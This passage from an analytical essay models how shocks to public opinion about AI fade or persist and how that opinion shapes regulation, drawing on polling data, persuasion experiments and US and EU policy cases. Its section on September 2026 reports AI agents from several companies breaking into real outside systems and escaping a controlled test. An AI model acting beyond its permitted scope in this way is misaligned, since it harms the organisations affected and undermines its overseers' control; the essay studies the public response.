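A pollster who asked only after each accident would find 52% and 51%, and might conclude that the first rise had lasted.

Even without a second accident, a few polls may not be enough to tell a fading spike from a lasting shift. Suppose the pollster runs *k* polls right after the event and *k* more some months later. If the rise is a spike, concern should have dropped by *D* points in between. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the pollster needs

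*k* ≥ 2(2.8σ/*D*)²

Here σ is the sampling error of one poll, about 1.6 points for 1,000 people chosen at random. With a half-life of three months, a 12-point jump loses 9 points in six months, so one poll at each date is enough to detect the loss. A 5-point jump loses 3.75 points and needs three polls at each date, or six in all. A 3-point jump needs 16 in all. Waiting longer helps only a little, because a jump can't lose more than its full size, and a longer wait makes it more likely that another event will move opinion.

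Some events do both: part of the jump fades and part stays. If *s* is the share that stays, a single event at time 0 gives

*C*(*t*) = *B* + *J*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*^(−λ*t*)]

Setting *s* to 0 gives a pure spike, and setting it to 1 gives a permanent shift. Most of the difficulty in forecasting the effect of an AI accident comes from estimating *s*.

### The attention cycle and the amplification of risk

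The equation doesn't explain why concern fades or why some events produce larger jumps than others. Researchers have a separate theory for each.

The economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle in 1972, using American interest in the environment as the main example. For some time, only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that the country can fix it quickly. Next they learn what a solution would require, which often includes giving up something they enjoy. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and attention declines until another issue takes its place. After that, the problem gets little attention, though usually more than before the cycle began, and the agencies and laws created during the period of alarm remain.

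Downs's cycle describes changes in salience, so attitudes may be the same at the end as at the start. Downs also limited the cycle to problems that most people don't suffer from directly. An accident at a distant data centre meets that condition, but widespread job losses wouldn't, because people who are out of work would stay aware of the problem without news coverage.

The social amplification of risk, a framework that Roger Kasperson and colleagues published in 1988, explains why the public's reaction to a hazard can be far larger or smaller than the physical harm. Information about the hazard passes through scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, and each may strengthen or weaken it. The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which killed nobody directly but led to stricter regulation and higher costs across the industry.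 People took it as a sign that experts didn't have the technology under control. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and does little damage could have the same effect.

In the shock model, amplification mainly determines *J*, and the attention cycle determines how quickly salience fades. A simulation can include both if it gives attitude and salience separate jumps and half-lives. Pollsters at The Argument made a similar distinction in June 2026 when discussing what might make AI matter more to voters. One of them feared it would take a crisis. They compared AI with abortion. Most Americans already opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but polls didn't show how badly the issue would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022.

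### Nuclear power after Fukushima

A model with one jump and one half-life does not do well on the Fukushima accident of March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at three reactors in Japan. This should be as easy a case as any for such a model, because people all over the world saw the same pictures.

| Country and pollster | Support before | Support soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
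| Japan, WIN-Gallup International | 62% | 39% | In *Asahi Shimbun* polls, no majority for restarting reactors until 2023 |
| China, WIN-Gallup International | 83% | 70% | – |
| Germany, WIN-Gallup International | 34% | 26% | By April 2023, 59% told the broadcaster ARD's pollsters that closing the last reactors was wrong |
| Britain, Ipsos MORI | 47% | 36% | 50% by December 2011 |
| United States, Gallup | 57% | – | 57% a year later |

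The "before" figures from WIN-Gallup International, a network of polling firms, may be inaccurate because it interviewed people in 47 countries a few weeks after the accident and asked what they had thought earlier. People are not good at remembering their old opinions. Gallup's American figure is more reliable because Gallup had asked the question only days before the earthquake. The British question was about building new power stations, so it measures something slightly different from general support.

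In Britain, the rise in opposition to nuclear power after the Fukushima accident was gone within nine months. In the United States there was no net change after a year, although support may have dipped and recovered in between. In Japan the change lasted about twelve years. The disaster's effects continued there, as tens of thousands of people couldn't go home, the clean-up dragged on, and every proposal to restart a reactor brought the accident back into the news. It also destroyed trust in the company and the officials responsible for safety. Opinion turned after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had sharply raised fuel prices, so the shift may not have been due to fading memories of the accident.

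Germany's response to the Fukushima accident shows why an event shouldn't be judged by its effect on attitudes alone. Support for nuclear power fell by only 8 points, from an already low level, yet the government shut eight reactors within months and set a date for closing the rest. Opposition was already widespread and well organised, and the accident came just before an important state election.

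A modeller simulating an AI disaster in one country should therefore let *s* vary between countries. It might be close to 0 where people only read about the disaster and close to 1 where they live with its consequences. Fukushima supports the direction of that difference, but one disaster isn't enough to estimate the values of *s*.

### September 2026

AI had something like its own shock in the late summer of 2026, though there was no disaster. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI said that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction.

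Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 respondents were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023), and a smaller survey that November found 43% (YouGov, 2023). The figure was 36% in a late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes. It then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, according to YouGov. Concern had therefore fallen by 10 points and recovered most of that loss before the events of 2026.

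In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared new survey results with those from 2023. Concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Because the surveys are three years apart, the comparison doesn't show that the change among liberals happened in September.

Other series suggest that much of the change came before Coxon resigned. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 46% at the start of April 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, before the resignation.

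The best evidence for a jump in September itself comes from a monthly question. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports a poll of 1,277 adults from 17 to 20 September, in which 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. But each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the difference is about 4, and the rise may be chance. Answers to the Quinnipiac question about harm in daily life had hardly changed since March.

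Some of that month's headlines implied a bigger change than the polls could show. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Without results for the same question from an earlier month, the "now" in Landymore's headline is unsupported. Americans were alarmed, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

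Even if opinion did jump, no survey can show how much each possible cause contributed. If concern rose by 6 points between late August and late September, the effects of the incidents and the resignation need only satisfy *J*₁ + *J*₂ = 6, so any split fits, including 6 and 0. Other possible causes were the election campaign and AI companies' calls for slower development, which 69% of respondents told Reuters they had followed in the news. Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't wouldn't separate these effects, because the two groups probably differed before September.

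Evidence from other countries can rule out a few explanations. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after the same series of warnings, so the American election is unlikely to be the only cause. A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, would help more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned Americans about AI in February and March, and 1,241 of them again in June and July. A further round could show who changed their minds over the summer and what they had thought beforehand, though it still couldn't separate the effects of two events in the same fortnight.

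It is still unclear whether the rise lasted. In Navigator Research's polls, the share of Americans who wanted the president and Congress to focus on AI kept rising in October, which would not be expected if the rise were a quickly fading spike. But that question measures salience, and the midterm campaign was then at its height. If the effect has a half-life of three months, the most useful comparison would be between polls from September 2026 and March 2027.

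### What messages do

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who hears what, but they are uncommon. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys, while 12.4% used experiments within surveys.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and struggle to connect with a danger that resembles nothing in their lives. They also note that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero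 through years of warnings from famous scientists, then rose in August 2025 when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

The salience of AI rose in September 2026, when warnings about extinction coincided with break-ins at real companies. The break-ins were much more concrete than a forecast, so the rise may not count against the message tests. The Quinnipiac University Poll gives the tests some support, because even that month 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. However, message tests measure how people react to a few sentences, which may not predict whether they will turn up to a meeting. Several of the researchers also work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, so they have an interest in finding messages that work, though not obviously in favouring any particular message.

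A longer argument about extinction can move some people. At an event of about an hour at Harvard University in March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk and then answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

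Most people, 61%, didn't change their answer. The change depended heavily on how much they already knew about the subject:

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

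The audience chose to attend a talk about a book with that title, which helps explain why their average estimate before Soares spoke was already about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree. Soares was also one of the study's two authors. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, so the result gives a possible value for *J* but none for the half-life.

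The pattern in the table is more useful to a modeller than the average. If people new to the argument change their views most, each wave of warnings should have less effect than the last, because fewer people will be hearing the argument for the first time. A simulation could multiply *J* by the share of people still unfamiliar with the argument. If that share fell from 80% to 40%, the same speech would have half the effect. However, the pattern comes from a small group, and the "expert" row depends on two people who lowered their estimates.

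### Party cues

A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders that people use to form an opinion on an issue. Cues matter most on new and complicated subjects, where following a trusted party saves a lot of effort. They can divide the public only if the parties send different ones. While leaders on both sides say roughly the same thing, or nothing, supporters of both parties can respond to events in the same way.

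WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports a YouGov survey of registered voters in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking still found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on people's overall concern about AI.

By 2026 there was a gap. In February, YouGov (2026) found Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust AI. Later surveys put figures on the difference:

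| Date | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 (WIOD) | AI could threaten humanity's existence | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| February–March 2026 (YouGov) | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| May 2026 (YouGov (2026)) | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| September 2026 (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)) | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

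The questions differ, so the last column does not show a trend. A question about "very serious" risks measures strong feelings, which may divide the parties more than mild ones do. The comparison of liberals and conservatives is better evidence, because YouGov compared answers about the same fear in both years. That gap went from 3 points in one direction to 17 in the other. American opinion on the dangers of AI is dividing politically, but not yet into one side for AI and one against it, since in May two thirds of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast.

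It is harder to say whether party cues caused the division. Democrats may have followed their leaders. They may also have become more worried because they distrust the president who would handle an AI emergency, or because young adults, who turned against AI fastest, lean Democratic. To isolate a cue's effect, researchers have to vary who delivers a message while keeping its content the same. Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed such an experiment in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, with messages on racial bias, automation and language models from different sources.

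Party cues can also change how long the effect of a shock lasts. In a hypothetical example, an accident raises concern by 10 points among supporters of both parties. Republican leaders say the problem is under control, and the increase among their supporters has a half-life of two months. Democratic leaders mention the accident in every speech, and the increase among their supporters has a half-life of a year. Six months later, 1.3 points of the increase remain among Republicans and 7.1 among Democrats, so an accident that at first affected both groups equally has produced a gap of nearly 6 points.

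A party's position on AI is difficult to predict. Leaders can reverse it for reasons unrelated to AI, and many of their supporters will follow. But it may be partly predictable. Guilbeault and colleagues cite research in which a language model trained on text from before a crisis could forecast the arguments partisans would make during it. This suggests that older disagreements, such as those about business or government, shape which side each party takes on a new issue. A simulation could start with a probability that the parties split over AI, then run one version where they do and one where they don't.

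### AI systems as persuaders

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest experiment on persuasion by AI so far. The experiment involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

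The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted people's opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than a point. Supplying a lot of apparent facts and evidence worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

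Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect fades exponentially, its half-life is about three weeks. But as with Fukushima, a single later measurement isn't enough to distinguish a steady fade from a quick drop to a level that lasts for years.

People are harder to move on candidates than on policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters by about 4 points out of 100, and the one that argued for Trump moved Harris's supporters by about 1.5. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved people who opposed their candidate by around 10 points.

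All these participants had agreed to take part in a study and were paid for it. Outside an experiment, many people would close the window. To see how much this matters, suppose that each month 10% of the public has a conversation that moves them 10 points towards supporting lighter regulation of AI, and that 40% of any effect is left a month later. The average shift *X* settles where

*X* = 0.4*X* + 0.1 × 10

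which gives about 1.7 points, hardly visible in a poll. If half the public had such a conversation every month, the shift would be 8.3 points. How many people have these conversations, and whether rival chatbots argue the other way, can therefore matter as much as how persuasive each one is.

AI systems also influence opinion by choosing what people see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of the social network X to either a chronological feed or an algorithmic one. After seven weeks, users who had switched to the algorithmic feed had moved towards more conservative positions on several political questions, but those who had switched away from it had not moved back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. In the shock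 model, this is a jump with a high *s*, caused by a settings change that was not reported in the news at the time.

A third route is feedback, in which an AI system can amplify a bias it learned from people and pass it on to others. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) showed people groups of faces and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Half the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their answers classified 65% of the groups as sad. When new participants saw its classifications, their own rate of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to 56%. People who interacted with other people showed no such increase.

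The equation for AI systems that repeat an idea, Δ*p* = *sq*(*a* − *p*), can represent this if the systems exaggerate whatever lean they find in the public. In that equation *s* is the chance that someone who hears the opposite view changes their mind. Let *a* = 0.5 + *g*(*p* − 0.5), where *g* is the degree of exaggeration. Then

Δ*p* = *sq*(*g* − 1)(*p* − 0.5)

With *g* at 2 and *sq* at 0.1, a lean of 3 points grows by 10% each round and reaches 7.8 points after ten rounds. In Glickman and Sharot's task, *g* was about 5. That is probably far too high for political opinion, because judging faces differs from judging a law, and companies train chatbots to sound balanced on contested questions. If a chatbot is more balanced than its users, *g* is below 1 and the lean shrinks. A modeller would have to measure *g* for each question and each new generation of systems.

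This means that the technology being simulated partly shapes public opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. A simulation in which AI improves quickly should therefore make chatbots more persuasive as AI improves, and extend their reach as they gain users. The companies that supply chatbots also have a stake in public opinion on AI regulation. If the public responds by demanding limits on persuasive chatbots and gets them, the effect should shrink again.

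Shocks, too, are better modelled as results of earlier events in the simulation. The break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 happened because they had built systems able to break in and had tested them on machines connected to the internet. If a modeller enters "AI agents escape a test" as a fixed event in a certain month, it will happen even in a run where a government has banned such tests. It would be better to give each test a small probability of going wrong, so that the number of frightening headlines depends on how many tests companies run, how capable their systems are, and how careful everyone became after the last scare.

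## From opinion to regulation

A simulation that models how events and news change public opinion also needs a rule for how governments respond to those changes. Policy responsiveness is how much government policy changes when public opinion changes.

Responsiveness is different from agreement between policy and majority opinion. Suppose AI rules can be scored from 0 (none) to 100 (the strictest possible). In Country A the public wants 60, and the law is at 60 because civil servants happened to prefer that level. After an accident the public wants 80, but the law stays at 60. In Country B the public also moves from 60 to 80, and parliament raises the law from 20 to 30. Country A's law agreed perfectly with opinion at first but did not respond when opinion changed. Country B's law moved half a point for each point of change in opinion, but it is still 50 points below what the public wants.

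A simulation mainly needs to model responsiveness, because opinion will change during the run. Agreement is also hard to measure, because pollsters rarely ask exactly how strict a law should be. They usually ask whether the government should do more or less than it does now.

### The thermostatic model

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien built a model around that kind of question in 1995. People behave like a thermostat: they ask for more of a policy when there is too little, and stop asking once they have enough. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of democracy*, write the public's side as

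*R*(*t*) = *W*(*t*) − *P*(*t*)

*W* is the level of policy the public wants, *P* is the actual level, and *R* is the relative preference, or how much more policy people want than they have. The government's side is

*P*(*t*) − *P*(*t* − 1) = *c* + *βR*(*t* − 1) + *γZ*(*t* − 1) + *u*(*t*)

*β* is the responsiveness of policy, *c* is a constant, *u* is random variation, and *Z* stands for other influences, such as which party governs. Policy responds to last year's preference because governments settle most of a year's budget the year before. In another version, Soroka and Wlezien multiply the public's influence by salience, *S*, which runs from 0 to 1, so *βR* becomes *βSR*.

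Suppose the public wants 60 throughout, the law starts at 20, *β* is 0.5, and nothing else affects policy.

| Year | Policy wanted | Actual policy, *S* = 1 | Demand for more, *S* = 1 | Actual policy, *S* = 0.2 | Demand for more, *S* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 27.6 | 32.4 |

When salience is high, demand for more regulation falls by three quarters in two years, even though nobody has changed their mind. A modeller who interpreted that fall as a loss of concern would wrongly expect the public to accept repeal.

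A law on AI can become weaker while its text stays the same, a complication that defence budgets don't have. For example, rules written for chatbots may hardly cover agents that spend money. In this model, if new technology takes 5 points a year off the effective strictness of the law, that strictness stops rising when *βSR* = 5. The gap between what people want and what they have then stays at 10 points with *S* at 1, and at 50 points with *S* at 0.2, even if the government responds to the public every year.

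### Where the thermostat works

Soroka and Wlezien compared public spending with spending preferences in the United States, Britain and Canada, and found that the connection varied by country and policy area. They expected federal systems to weaken the public's response, because people can't easily tell what "the government" is doing when several governments act at once. That matters for AI in the United States, where a Californian may respond to a new state law by asking for less federal regulation.

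They also warn that a positive *β* doesn't prove that politicians follow the public, since both may be reacting to something else, such as an AI accident.

A larger test by Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, *Beyond the Thermostat*, shows where the model fails. They doubt that most people know what the government is doing on most issues, and propose that people infer it from which party holds the White House. People assume the government is doing more under a Democratic president and less under a Republican one.

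In one illustration, a third of voters want more government than either party offers, a third want less than either, and a third want an amount in between. Only the middle third change their answer when the presidency changes party, but that is enough to raise the share asking for more government from 33% under a Democrat to 67% under a Republican.

To test this, Coggins and colleagues built 66 series of American opinion from surveys going back about 60 years. For each issue, they calculated how far opinion moved per year, on average, towards or away from the president's party. Opinion moved away from the president's party on 20 of 21 issues where the parties regularly disagree, and the movement was significant on about half of those 20. On business regulation, opinion moved 0.41 points a year, or about 3 points over an eight-year presidency.

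Opinion on ten issues without steady party positions, such as education and public lands, did not move significantly away from the president's party. Opinion on science and technology moved towards the president's party by 1.5 points a year. Support for equal rights for black people, women and gay people rose over decades, whoever was president. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues later used these results to define three types of issue: partisan, nonpartisan and cultural shift. They sorted the issues by judgement, so the classification of borderline ones is open to some argument.

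### Which kind of issue is AI?

AI looked nonpartisan in 2023, but Democrats have since become more worried about it than Republicans. AI also raises the question of how far government should regulate business, on which the parties have stable positions. AI is probably becoming a partisan issue, though the change is recent and could reverse.

The growth in worry since 2025 fits the thermostat model, because the Republican president has favoured light regulation. It fits other explanations just as well, including job fears and the break-ins by AI agents. The model also does not easily explain YouGov's finding that fear of human extinction had risen only among liberals. If people were reacting to policy, conservatives who want moderate rules should have become more worried too.

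In a simulation that runs past the 2028 election, demand for regulation should change differently depending on which of the three types of issue AI is. Suppose a Democrat wins and no AI law passes. If AI is a partisan issue, demand should fall, because many people will assume that the new government is already acting. If it's nonpartisan, the change of president should make no consistent difference. If it's a cultural shift, demand should keep rising as wary young adults replace older people. The cultural shift has the least support so far, since concern about AI has already fallen once and attitudes to equality took decades to change.

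### From concern to binding rules

Many people expect public worry to produce regulation whatever the details of the model. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) bases this on the history of cars, television and the internet, which all caused problems that led the public to demand action and policymakers to respond. The internet fits this pattern poorly, because Congress has passed few laws restricting internet companies despite thirty years of complaints.

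The argument needs four premises: that concern is widespread, that it becomes salient, that politicians respond to it, and that the rules they make bind the companies.

Few people dispute that concern about AI is widespread, but it is less clear what policies the concerned public would accept. Support for government action is usually higher when survey questions mention no downsides, and people who want "more regulation" could mean anything from a yearly audit to a ban. Still, most Americans tell pollsters they would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety standards, so it is fairly safe to assume that public concern includes some support for regulation.

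The salience of AI is less certain. AI rose quickly up Americans' list of priorities in autumn 2026 but remained well below the cost of living. In a five-country survey from June 2025 that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Problems also compete, and *On Policy Responsiveness* notes that when one gets worse, demand for attention to others can change. A recession could push AI off the agenda, or push it to the top if people blamed AI for the recession.

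The third premise conflicts with *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), a well-known study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They examined 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002, comparing each outcome with the preferences of middle-income Americans, the preferences of the richest tenth or so, and the positions of major interest groups. Middle-income opinion predicted government action when considered alone, but its effect was close to zero once they included the other two factors.

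Critics replied that rich and middle-income people usually want the same thing. Omar Bashir argued that their preferences are too closely correlated for the method to separate their influence reliably. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the rest, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Gilens and Page respond that it is "democracy by coincidence" when people get what they want because richer people also want it.

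The dispute matters most to a simulation when the groups disagree, as they may about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that optimism about AI is concentrated among men and better-off people. Among interest groups, technology investors fund political committees to elect candidates who oppose AI regulation, while unions, privacy groups and safety organisations lobby for it. The 2014 study supports giving organised groups a separate term in *Z*, but it does not support setting *β* to zero.

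There is little evidence on AI itself. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million Twitter messages about AI from the public with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. When the public talked more about AI, Congress tended to do so afterwards. This held for AI in general and for its economic aspects, but not for its ethical aspects.

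Members of Congress did raise ethical questions, in 28% of their messages by Schiff's count, compared with only 5% of the public's. They probably got the subject from someone other than the public. However, Twitter users are not representative of the public, and members of Congress can discuss an issue without legislating on it.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Officials' support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Concern among the public rose by a similar amount in those years. Officials may have followed the public, or they may have changed their views independently after trying ChatGPT and reading the same newspapers as the public.

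In the same survey, 52% of respondents felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Three years later, many local governments were fighting over data centres.

### Does salience spoil the rules?

Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, accepts that AI will become a salient political issue and thinks this will often make policy worse. AI's effects spread through complicated systems, so most people can't see what it has done. Once AI job losses are a big issue, people will blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause. Politicians will then attach AI to causes they already supported, such as fighting big corporations or protecting children. Support for AI rules will depend on the economy and the national mood, and only weakly on the actual risks, so Leicht expects AI policy to be volatile when salience is high.

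This threatens the fourth premise, because a rule can be popular, strict and aimed at the wrong thing. Leicht's example is a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which Leicht considers so badly designed that even some supporters defend it only as a message. Leicht would keep precise work such as frontier safety rules and treaties away from public attention for now. Large-scale redistribution after job losses, however, needs public backing to pass.

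A modeller can represent part of this by letting the standard deviation of the random term *u* grow with salience. Suppose again that the public wants 40 points more regulation. If *S* is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 2, the expected rise in policy is 4 points, and there is about a 2% chance that it falls instead. If *S* is 1 and the standard deviation is 15, the expected rise is 20 points, but the chance of a fall is about 9%. These numbers are invented and measure only how strict a law is, so the simulation would need a second variable for whether the law addresses the right danger.

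Those who want to raise salience answer that without popular pressure, policy won't be a careful compromise. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public isn't paying attention, lobbyists and officials decide policy. They expect the technology lobby and the Trump administration to favour faster development in that case, so advocates who wait quietly would lose. They cite the success of the cryptocurrency lobby and nearly 300 interest groups credited with changing American policy since 1945.

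Leicht replies that AI isn't like tobacco, because the pro-regulation side has money, expertise and allies in Washington, and that companies should want a deal now because a later backlash would bring harsher rules. But this argument also depends on public pressure, since if companies compromise because they fear angry voters, somebody has to make that threat believable. The remaining disagreement is about whether the threat works better when campaigners hold it in reserve or when they use it, and Leicht gives no case that would settle it.

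### What happened in the United States

Most Americans want more AI regulation, so any new rule will seem to be a response to public opinion, even if opinion had no effect on it. Better evidence of influence would be an outcome that changed when opinion changed, differed between places where opinion differed, or came directly from a vote.

**Proposals to bar state AI laws.** In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That vote overstates the opposition, since even Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. Leicht thinks the ban failed because groups with little in common, from Nashville musicians to people who fear human extinction, all disliked it. State governors and attorneys general were also defending their own powers.

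Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later, milder proposal from a Republican and a Democrat in the House. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it offered twice-yearly audits of four leading AI companies in return for the freeze, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has fought every federal attempt to override state laws since December 2025.

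Nearly all the visible opposition came from organised groups, though public opinion may have helped them. The shift from ten years with nothing in return to three years with audits is what one would expect if politicians anticipated trouble with voters, but also if they were engaged in ordinary bargaining after a defeat. The case fits Leicht's view that public pressure is better at stopping things than at designing them.

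In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have exposed developers of the largest AI models to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires those developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. National concern about AI was flat between those dates in both the Gallup and Pew series, so a change in opinion probably doesn't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The bill itself had changed. SB 53 followed advice from an expert group that Newsom had appointed, and Anthropic endorsed it.

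New York's RAISE Act also became weaker on its way into law. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Public support was high throughout, so it can't explain the cut.

Both laws passed while AI was a minor issue for voters, which is evidence against the claim that nothing passes without mass pressure. They also suggest that quiet politics produces duties to publish and report, with modest penalties.

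On 3 November 2026, voters decided data-centre policy directly through 41 local ballot measures, although nine were non-binding. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have favoured them. In the remaining measure, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for large developments.

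This is the clearest evidence in the group that opinion mattered, but the opinion may not have been about AI. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, which could include a brewery. The 41 places also aren't a representative sample of the country. By Bonatesta's breakdown, 21 of the measures were in Ohio, and such votes tend to happen where opponents have already organised. A company can also build in the next county, so a simulation should treat each ban as a delay and an added cost, and work out separately whether bans become common enough to limit computing power.

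Bonatesta reports that Democrats won majorities in at least 11 more state legislative chambers in the same elections. Democratic officials in the survey by Hatz and colleagues were more favourable to AI regulation, so stricter state laws may follow. But AI was not among voters' leading issues, so in a simulation, an election mostly about other things can change AI policy.

**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The timing suggests that the accord was a response to public alarm, since it came weeks after the break-ins and before the midterms. Two weeks before the accord, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate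 but might not do so quickly.

However, the break-ins gave officials their own reasons to act, and some companies had been asking for a slower pace. A voluntary accord may also be a way to prevent a law. Under the thermostatic model, demand for action should have eased if the public had treated the accord as real regulation, but the salience of AI rose again in October. People may not have heard of the accord, or may have wanted more.

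### Europe's loud and quiet rules

The European Union has regulated AI more heavily than the United States, and public opinion seems to have affected some of its rules much more than others. The original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. After ChatGPT made these models famous, the European Parliament added rules for them. France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI companies, pushed for self-regulation in late 2023, and the final law imposed fairly light requirements on most general-purpose models.

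An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. It also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, starting in December 2026. The ban followed an outcry over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The delay had little to do with voters. Companies had lobbied for it, and the technical standards they needed weren't ready.

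The same institutions therefore used a single text to tighten a rule that people were angry about and loosen one that few had heard of. We can't tell from one case how general this pattern is, but a modeller could allow for it by giving each rule its own *S*, since a single value for the salience of AI would have moved both rules in the same direction.

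## From opinion to adoption: trust, use and dependence

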